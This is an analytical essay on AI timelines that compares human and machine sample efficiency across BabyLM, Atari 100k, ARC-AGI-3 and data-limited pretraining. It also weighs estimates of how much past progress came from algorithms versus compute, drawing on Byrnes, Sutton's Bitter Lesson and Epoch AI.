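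Byrnes's examples for the early end are weaker than they look. The transformer already existed in 2018, so the five years to GPT-4 show how fast people can develop an idea they already have, but Byrnes needs to estimate when someone will have the idea. He divides the remaining work into three parts. The first is to work out the learning algorithm of the cortex and neighbouring regions. The second is to design the innate drives. He thinks an AI may need only a few, such as curiosity and an interest in human speech, and says a competent researcher might get these right in a couple of tries or might find them very hard. Finally, engineers have to debug the system, speed it up and train it.

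Byrnes has shortened his estimate for that last part. In 2021 he estimated three to six years to build mature tools for a new algorithm, based on the seven years between deep learning's first great success in 2012 and GPT-2 in 2019. He now expects scaling and training to add "only a couple years", partly because he thinks very little research separates the first impressive results from superintelligence. At that pace, someone would have to find the algorithm by about 2028 for an arrival in 2030, or by about 2048 for an arrival in 2050.

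In the chapter on learning from scratch, Byrnes is less definite about the timing than his range suggests. He sees no good reason to rule out people understanding the cortex well enough within 20 years, or even 5, but adds that it might take 100.

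## Tests of how much data machines need compared with people

Children hear far fewer words than LLMs read. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million, according to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay that appeared on the forum LessWrong in June. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, trained on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That makes

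4 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁸ = 400,000

tokens for every word the child heard. The essay puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude, but its own figures make it more than five.

LeCun prefers to count bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At two bytes a token, Llama 4 Scout's training text takes up 8 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child and the LLM have received about the same amount of data. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun assumed that the eyes send data ten times faster, which put the child far ahead. The lower rate has better support, because measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, which works out to 1.5 megabytes a second for two human eyes after removing the overlap between them.

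These two counts support opposite conclusions. A child learns hundreds of thousands of times more efficiently than an LLM when measured in words, which suggests that a far better learning algorithm exists. In that case, Cotra's factor of 1,000 would be a flaw that someone could remove. But the child has no advantage when the data is measured in bytes, and a machine that learned like a child might need as much experience as a child gets. LeCun draws the second conclusion when he argues for training on video.

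Neither count measures how much of the data the learner can use. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what it received a moment earlier. Text is less repetitive, but a model trained only on text has to infer what "zebra" means from the words around it. A child who hears the word while looking at a zebra already sees a striped, horse-shaped animal and only has to attach the label. Children also choose much of their data. One commenter on the essay points out that people look for information they lack and have their mistakes corrected, whereas an LLM in its first stage of training is trained on whatever text comes next.

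Byrnes raised the case of blind people in reply. He thinks that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he hadn't checked the figure. Yet people who are blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant, and the same is true of deafblind people. On his figure, a blind 12-year-old would have taken in about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of the information in the LLM's text. The LessWrong essay's guess is that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision, in which case the blind child would still have taken in much more information than the LLM. The total remains uncertain, but the example counts against the idea that human intelligence depends on a huge amount of video.

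### Grammar from a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, avoids some of this accounting by training language models on about as many words as a child hears and testing what they learn. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set this year's limits at 10 million words for the small track and 100 million for the larger one, and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Teams may train on the text up to ten times and use as much compute as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

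One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people pick the intended sentence about 89% of the time. In the first year, the best model on the 100-million-word track scored about 85%, the same as Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens.

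The best entries have been transformers with changes to the training task, rather than a new paradigm. The 2025 winner of the small track learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words it hid during training. Putting easy text first, as a parent or school might, brought little improvement.

A child's supply of words is therefore roughly enough for a transformer to learn English grammar, at least as BLiMP measures it. It is much harder to say whether those words are enough for the rest of what a 12-year-old learns from language. BabyLM also includes tests of everyday knowledge and of keeping track of objects in a story, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats those scores as supplementary because they are noisier. The children had also seen, touched and wanted the things they heard about, and the text does not include that experience.

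### Two hours of Atari

A benchmark called Atari 100k tests learning by trial and error. The agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, with each action lasting four frames, which comes to a little under two hours of play. The human scores come from a professional tester who had practised each game for about as long. Researchers convert the agent's score to

(agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play),

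so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means human level.

EfficientZero V2, from 2024, has a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. It is based on MuZero and plans with a learned model of the game in much the same way. To learn from less play, it limits its search to a few promising actions and repeatedly uses its latest model to reanalyze recordings of earlier play. EfficientZero V2 uses 400,000 frames of each game. MuZero used 50,000 times as many, but its scores were much higher.

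The averages conceal a very uneven record:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The agent beats the human in 15 of the 26 games, mostly fast ones that award points often. In nine games, the human beats every deep-learning agent in the comparison. In most of those, points are rare or the player has to explore a large area, so an agent that begins with random moves may never discover what earns points.

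People start a new game already assuming that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much this helps by redrawing a platform game so that its objects were no longer recognizable. Players took under two minutes to finish the original but more than twenty to finish the redrawn version, which they explored almost at random. A reinforcement learning agent, tested on a smaller game, was hardly affected by most of these changes because it had no prior knowledge of the objects. This is good evidence that much of a person's speed in a new game comes from what they already know.

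Byrnes objects to how such results count experience. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games and had simulated the other 40 million or so internally, he would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. A person who goes over a memory or imagines a game stops attending to the world meanwhile, so the brain can't get millions of extra games this way. Another commenter wondered whether the brain might run fast unconscious simulations. Byrnes doesn't find that plausible, but neither cites an experiment that would settle the question.

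For a forecaster, the distinction matters less than Byrnes suggests. If an agent has a good enough model of its world, it can practice inside the model using only compute. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game, and outperformed earlier agents that used a hundred times more data. It learned most of what the controls do even when only 100 of those hours included a record of the keys pressed. But 2,500 hours is more than a person works in a year, and *Minecraft* is far simpler than an office.

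### Fixed text and unlimited compute

LLM developers have had little reason to use text sparingly, because more was always available. That is changing, because each year web text grows by about 3% while pre-training compute grows fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text if compute is unlimited. They limited the text to 200 million tokens, somewhat more than a child hears.

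Their first attempts used the standard recipe, which is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both eventually made the model worse at predicting new text, because it had memorised the old. Much stronger weight decay, up to 30 times the usual setting, fixed this. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, then fell steadily with size:

*L* = 0.05 ÷ *N*¹·⁰² + 3.43,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues got below that by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns.

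| Method | Best possible loss (estimated) | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last column shows how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to do as well. Its two larger figures are extrapolations to infinitely large models. For the best system that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the ratio was 3.75. The gains held with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

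They also report a 17.5-fold data saving when they continued training an existing LLM on mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. I would trust this figure less than the others as a general estimate of the data saved, because the larger run kept its original settings, and changing the batch size alone had already raised the score on the smaller set from 30.6% to 34.5%.

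In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that ten models of 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion, a tenfold saving in data. That is close to the number of words a child learns from, so it gives a rough idea of what today's methods can get from that amount of language. Even with ample compute, the result is equivalent to training a standard model on only about a three-hundredth of the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3.

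Larger models may not close much more of the gap. The usual scaling law for LLMs is

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β,

where *D* is the number of tokens and *E* is the part of the loss that nothing can remove. When developers split their compute well, the terms for model size and data are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could double without raising the loss. With β near 0.3, that would let the data shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over-parameterized* arrives at the same factor and sets it against a gap of three to six orders of magnitude.

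This weakens one argument in the LessWrong essay, that the brain is efficient partly because of its size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest LLMs have parameters. If brains followed the same law, size could explain at most a tenfold gain in efficiency. The law is only a rough guide here, though. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that it fits badly when models repeat limited text, because the penalty for scarce data grows with model size.

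Other methods also reduce the amount of text a model needs. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the input as an extra exercise, which helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents on the themes of existing ones. Adding its output to the training text brought up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Some of these methods might combine, but multiplying their factors would probably overstate the total saving, since several of them prevent the same memorisation.

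So extra compute can make up for limited data, but it takes a lot of compute. Training five 1.4-billion-parameter models for 16 passes each over 200 million tokens, as Kim and colleagues' recipe suggests, uses about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A small model sized for one efficient pass over the same text would use about a ten-thousandth of that. Companies can afford this for a small and valuable data set, such as one firm's records, but not for all the text used to train an LLM.

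### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player works out something new. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player must discover the rules and what counts as winning by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, and every leading LLM scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

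The score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 20 moves where a person needs 10 gets 25%. The human figure was at first the second-best of ten new players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let luck decide too much, because one unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach. The foundation now uses the median of the players who finished the level, an easier standard. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests.

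LLMs went from near zero to full marks in eight months. The table combines figures from The Decoder, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.25% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
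| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes how the model kept compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. The model thus built a small world model of each game, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only repeat what people have written.

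The score measures how many moves a player makes, not how much thinking goes into them. Astra's run cost about $19,000, while a human tester cost about $13 a game. Astra had also been trained on trillions of tokens before the test, though the human players had decades of experience.

A more serious doubt is whether developers trained their models on games of this type, which they could have done once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic used.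 The test also predates Astra, whose scores are far higher.

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness.

### Small networks on the older puzzles

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Results on these puzzles are some of the best evidence that a small network with the right design can compete with an LLM.

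Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, introduced a recursive network of only 7 million parameters. The network drafts an answer, then revises it several times by feeding the draft back into itself. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than several well-known LLMs of the time.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's network simplified an earlier one, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had a slow module and a fast one loosely modelled on the brain. Researchers then removed parts to see which mattered. The brain-like structure had attracted most of the attention but contributed the least. ARC Prize's staff found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well as the two modules. The repeated revision helped a great deal, and so did training on rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles. Most of the ability came from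 training on the examples in the test puzzles themselves, and little carried over from other puzzles. On hard Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that one network did better than two, and that two layers did better than four.

An even simpler design has since done better. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch in about four hours on one H100. It solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its makers tailored it to the task, for instance by building in the two-dimensional layout of the grids. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each.

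These small systems learn to solve grid puzzles from very little data and cost almost nothing. But GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% and 95.8% on the two versions, and it can also write software.

A fair comparison gives both designs the same data and compute and tunes both equally well. New designs tend to do badly in such comparisons. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order, had seemed to learn more from limited text than ordinary LLMs. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary LLM, but most of this apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary LLM. When they trained both with strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary LLM's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are about level.

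None of the designs tested here has beaten a scaled-up LLM on those terms at a general task. V-JEPA 2's success with a robot arm is a partial exception, but the task was narrow and the systems it was compared with weren't LLMs. These results are weaker evidence against the alternative designs than they may seem, because nobody has spent a frontier LLM's budget on one.

### Learning that lasts

The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 differ because the model retains more in one set-up than in the other. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. The developer's features also preserve its private reasoning between moves and summarise old material when the input gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported their effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% with them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims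 GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts such features as long as the developer offers them to every customer and didn't design them for the test.

Memory can also be stored outside the model. Alexis Fox and co-authors won this year's ARC Prize paper award for a system that records everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. The weights don't change in any of these cases. The model improves during a game because it has better access to what it has already seen and done.

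Changing the weights is riskier because the model can forget what it already knew. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then retested it on old ones. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 71% with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the network. When they updated only the few memory slots that the new facts activated most distinctively, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. This method resembles Sutton's plan to change only the few weights that need changing, and it worked in a transformer.

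An 11% loss would be tolerable once, but not if it happened every week. The experiment also tested facts, which are easier to store separately than a skill such as judging which customers will pay late. A proper test of learning on the job would follow a model through hundreds of related tasks, measure whether it did better on the last than on the first, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. ARC-AGI-3 does something like this within a single game, where later levels build on earlier ones.

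### Does the gap dissolve?

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argues that most of the apparent gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, distances and other people. A self-driving system starts with far less knowledge and has to run on a computer that fits inside a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the driver has several thousand times as many synapses. The essay predicts that familiar methods, including world models, replay and synthetic data, will close most of the remaining gap, and that most of these methods will use more compute.

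Its author concludes that Byrnes is wrong to expect human-level AI from a gaming graphics card, and that so are those who think AGI is far away. Even an AI that needed a hundred times more data than a person could replace many workers, because a company only has to train it once and can then run as many copies as it likes.

The tests support part of this. Prior knowledge explains much of the difference between people and machines in Atari, and LLMs with rich prior knowledge now learn small games in fewer moves than people. But LLMs train on about a hundred thousand times more words than children hear, and the savings measured in language training are closer to tenfold. The essay's explanation for the rest has to be what children see and feel, which is harder to accept because blind and deafblind children can also learn language.

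Byrnes replied that his argument had never depended on comparing a person's 30 hours of driving with a machine's billions of miles. To stand in for a human childhood, he proposed giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argued that if any known algorithm could learn to drive this way, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

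This is a better test of general learning than any of the benchmarks, because a system can succeed on one of those through assumptions that suit it. EfficientZero V2 can't read, and a network built for grid puzzles can't drive. Even ARC-AGI-3 measures how fast a system learns small, orderly environments after someone else has decided what it should know beforehand. Success there can be narrow. When Duke University researchers gave Opus 4.6 software written for one of the games, it scored 97% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

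The essay's author disputes that Byrnes's experiment would be easy, because the resulting system might be too large for a car. But the author gives only a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for world models that carry over to new situations.

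Another commenter compares the current situation to the one 20 years before the transformer was invented, in that the ingredients seem to be available but it isn't clear how to combine them. He thinks someone could find the combination at any time and scale it up within a year. He also expects LLMs to reach a slower-learning kind of AGI without it, as they grow from ten trillion parameters towards a quadrillion on hardware he thinks is three to five years away.

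## How much past progress came from ideas and how much from scale

How long it would take to turn a new learning method into human-level AI depends partly on what has driven progress so far. If progress came mostly from a steady supply of ideas, forecasters can reasonably expect researchers to keep finding them, but if it came mostly from larger training runs, a new architecture may need enormous runs too.

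Researchers separate the effect of ideas from the effect of scale by measuring algorithmic progress. They fix a level of performance, find how much compute the best method of each year needed to reach it, and calculate how long that amount took to halve.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their standard was AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep learning boom. It had the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1% of pictures. By 2019 a network called EfficientNet could match that with a forty-fourth of the compute. Since 44 is about 2 to the power 5.5, the requirement had halved 5.5 times in seven years:

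84 months ÷ 5.5 ≈ 15 months per halving.

Hernandez and Brown estimate that the computation needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. EfficientNet reached that accuracy with 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as much calculation per pass. But the figure depends on small choices, such as when to stop training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

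### A gain of 22,000 times

The first large estimate for language models came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Few of the models in their data had the same score, so they fitted a formula to more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. It is the usual scaling law with time added:

*L* = *A* ÷ (*N* e^(*at*))^α + *B* ÷ (*D* e^(*bt*))^β,

where *t* is the number of years since the starting date, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which better methods stretch the model's size *N* and its data *D*. A model built later therefore predicts text better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The best fit had the required compute halving about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

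Between 2014 and 2023, this rate compounds to a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold, and Ho and colleagues credit scale with 60–95% of the improvement in performance. They estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

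They also cite a 2021 study by Dorner that is closer to the learning Sutton and Silver have in mind. In Atari games and simulated physics tasks, the amount of experience the best reinforcement learning agents needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. This is fast, but these simulations give quick and exact feedback.

No two models in Ho and colleagues' data differed in efficiency by anywhere near 22,000 times. The researchers warned that some improvements might save a lot of compute in large models but little in small ones, which their formula did not account for.

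### Two changes that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with and without the well-known improvements of the period, such as better optimisers. Most of these improvements cut the required compute by less than half. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

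The group then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to typical 2023 training runs gives a factor of 352.

They found one other change whose value grew with scale. Until 2022, developers made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting the balance saved a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. The remaining changes they counted saved a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the saving from the first scale-dependent change gives a total of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

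So the trend could come largely from one invention and a correction, which developers then applied in ever larger runs, rather than from a stream of inventions. The measured rate also depends on the starting point. For the same series of modern models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency grows by 63% a year if they compare it with an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all if they compare it with an ordinary transformer.

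Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts much of this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. But he points out that even the largest experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs whose efficiency they were meant to explain. The largest models had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also worked far less on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The factor of 352 is therefore doubtful, but the finding that the gap widens is more secure.

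This is encouraging for people who expect a new paradigm, because it suggests that rare changes of architecture matter more than years of small refinements. But it also makes it harder to predict when those changes will come, because a smooth curve no longer shows how often they happen. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious and treats scale-dependence as only weak evidence that past rates are a bad guide to future ones.

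### What the newest figures count

Ho's best guess has risen to a tenfold saving each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this includes the training that follows text prediction. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure for the yearly saving in the compute needed to match an earlier model.

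A few models can badly distort estimates of how fast algorithms improve. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by running their own experiments. They combined the published training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and tested the resulting small models on fairly easy questions. Better text saved a factor of 12, and better recipes saved a factor of 3.7. Using both saved a factor of about 15, well below the roughly 44 that multiplying the two would give.

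The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Performance held fixed | Period | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, at each year's typical scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Easy questions, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
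| MIRI | General ability, including later training | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | General ability, including later training | early 2026 | 10× (2–50×) |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If better methods and data also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold each year, they account for nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share is 30% if the yearly cut is twofold and about 70% if it is fiftyfold.

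*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports a lower share than any of these. It analysed 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025 and found that compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best ones. For models that only had to reach a modest fixed score, the large developers cut the required compute 50-fold. Better methods quickly spread ability to cheaper models, but developers who wanted the best model mostly had to build a bigger one.

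Much of the progress credited to ideas came from work other than improving learning algorithms. Patel and Han's largest gain came from choosing text more carefully, which would do little for an agent that gathers its own experience. They also think work on architecture was valuable mainly because it let developers use more compute without training breaking down. If they are right, separating the contributions of ideas and scale is slightly misleading, because the best ideas made scale possible.

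### Byrnes's case for ignoring the trend

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), argues that the core learning algorithm of LLMs has barely improved. Apart from the transformer and the correct balance of model size and training text, he thinks researchers have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.

His check on this is nanochat, a small open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, which is about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

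6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (software tuned to the chips) × 8 (better text) = 600.

These factors are guesses that fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) attributes a similar fall, a 700-fold cut in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level, entirely to algorithmic progress.

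After one reader listed about 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's group hadn't tested, Byrnes roughly doubled his estimate. Another reader objected that he should have counted reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which he had left out because it was hard to express as an efficiency gain. This training gave LLMs abilities in mathematics and programming that older models didn't have at any size their makers tried. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 finding that, on some benchmarks, the step to reasoning models was as large as the step to the transformer.

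The second objection affects the forecast dates. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of a nine-year median wait for the next advance as large as the transformer assumes that the last one came in 2017. If reasoning models count, the last one came in 2024, and the same rule gives a median wait of about two years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which advances someone judges to be big ideas. With either date, the next advance may not be a self-learning architecture.

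Byrnes says he has little interest in forecasting LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls today's curves of compute against performance "irrelevant" to the paradigm he expects, because a different learning algorithm will have a different curve. LSTMs and transformers already have different curves. He adds that the new systems won't depend on a stock of human data, so they will have no equivalent of the large efficiency gains LLMs got from better text. If the new systems need little compute, researchers can test changes far more quickly than they can with LLMs.

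He is right that nobody can use the LLM trend to predict when an unknown algorithm will arrive, because a halving time describes how quickly people improved a method they already had. But if LLM history is irrelevant, it can't support his claim that the next curve will be much better, so that claim rests on evidence from the brain. As the transformer showed, a better curve can also make much larger runs worthwhile.

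### What the Bitter Lesson says

Both sides of this argument appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay Sutton published in 2019. Sutton argues that over seventy years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers who add human knowledge to a system improve it quickly, but progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use more compute overtakes theirs.

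Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to encode how masters think, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of moves. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only the means of discovering knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself.

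LLM developers cite the essay as a reason to build larger data centres, because a transformer has almost no linguistics built in and improves reliably with compute. But Sutton told Patel that LLMs, besides using vast compute, also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge in their training text. He said systems that learn from experience could overtake them, which he would see as another instance of the lesson.

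The essay supports both readings because it makes one claim about how general a method is and another about whether it improves with more compute, and LLMs fit the second claim better than the first. A self-learning agent is more general than an LLM, but nobody has yet shown one that gains broad ability from additional compute as reliably.

The lesson also doesn't imply that a general method will need little compute. The general methods in Sutton's examples were often less efficient than the specialized methods they beat, and they won because compute became plentiful. Gundlach's result comes close to measuring the same effect, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. Someone who relies on the Bitter Lesson should therefore expect the first successful self-learning architecture to use a lot of compute, even if a later version can run on 20 watts. The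 essay also gives no rate at which people find such methods, so it can't be used to predict when one will arrive.

### Why a new architecture might need a large laboratory

Some forecasters think that compute limits research long before the final training run, an argument Ho sets out for Epoch AI. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas do well in small tests and then fail in large ones. Other ideas fail in small tests but would have worked in large ones. For example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, because the model was too weak to benefit. Researchers could have had the idea in 2019, but they needed a much larger model to find out that it worked.

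Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at scale, although the model itself looks like a counterexample to the need for scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with 2.8 million chip hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on faster chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point in economic terms. If researchers and experimental compute are strong complements, like drivers and lorries, adding more of one achieves little without more of the other.

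How much this would delay a self-learning architecture depends on the scale at which its advantage first becomes visible. If a convincing test takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, an H100 running at 40% of its full speed could finish it in seven hours, and a graduate student with one could try a new variant every day. If the test takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the lifetime anchor, a university with a hundred H100s would need more than nine months for each attempt, while a company with 100,000 could run more than a thousand attempts a year.

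Byrnes expects something closer to the low-compute case, in which the compute objection mostly disappears. Gundlach's group warns that some algorithms may perform worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. A small laboratory would discard such an algorithm, and nobody knows how many people have already done so.

Experience may limit progress more than compute does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes the objection that AI will need millions of records of people doing every job, which would take years or decades to collect. The paper looks for bottlenecks of this kind and concludes that they would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

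A system that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need millions of records, but slow feedback would delay both its learning and the research on it. If a fitness agent needs a month to see whether its advice worked, its developers need at least a month to judge each change to the learning algorithm. They can test several versions at once, but more hardware doesn't shorten the wait.

### What existing data centres change

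The usual reply is that the expensive part of the work is already done. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and according to Epoch AI, the largest one now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of full speed, it would perform

1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second,

enough to repeat GPT-4's training calculation in about nine hours. The inventors of the transformer had nothing like this. A company that found a promising architecture today could increase its training compute a million-fold as fast as its engineers could make the software work.

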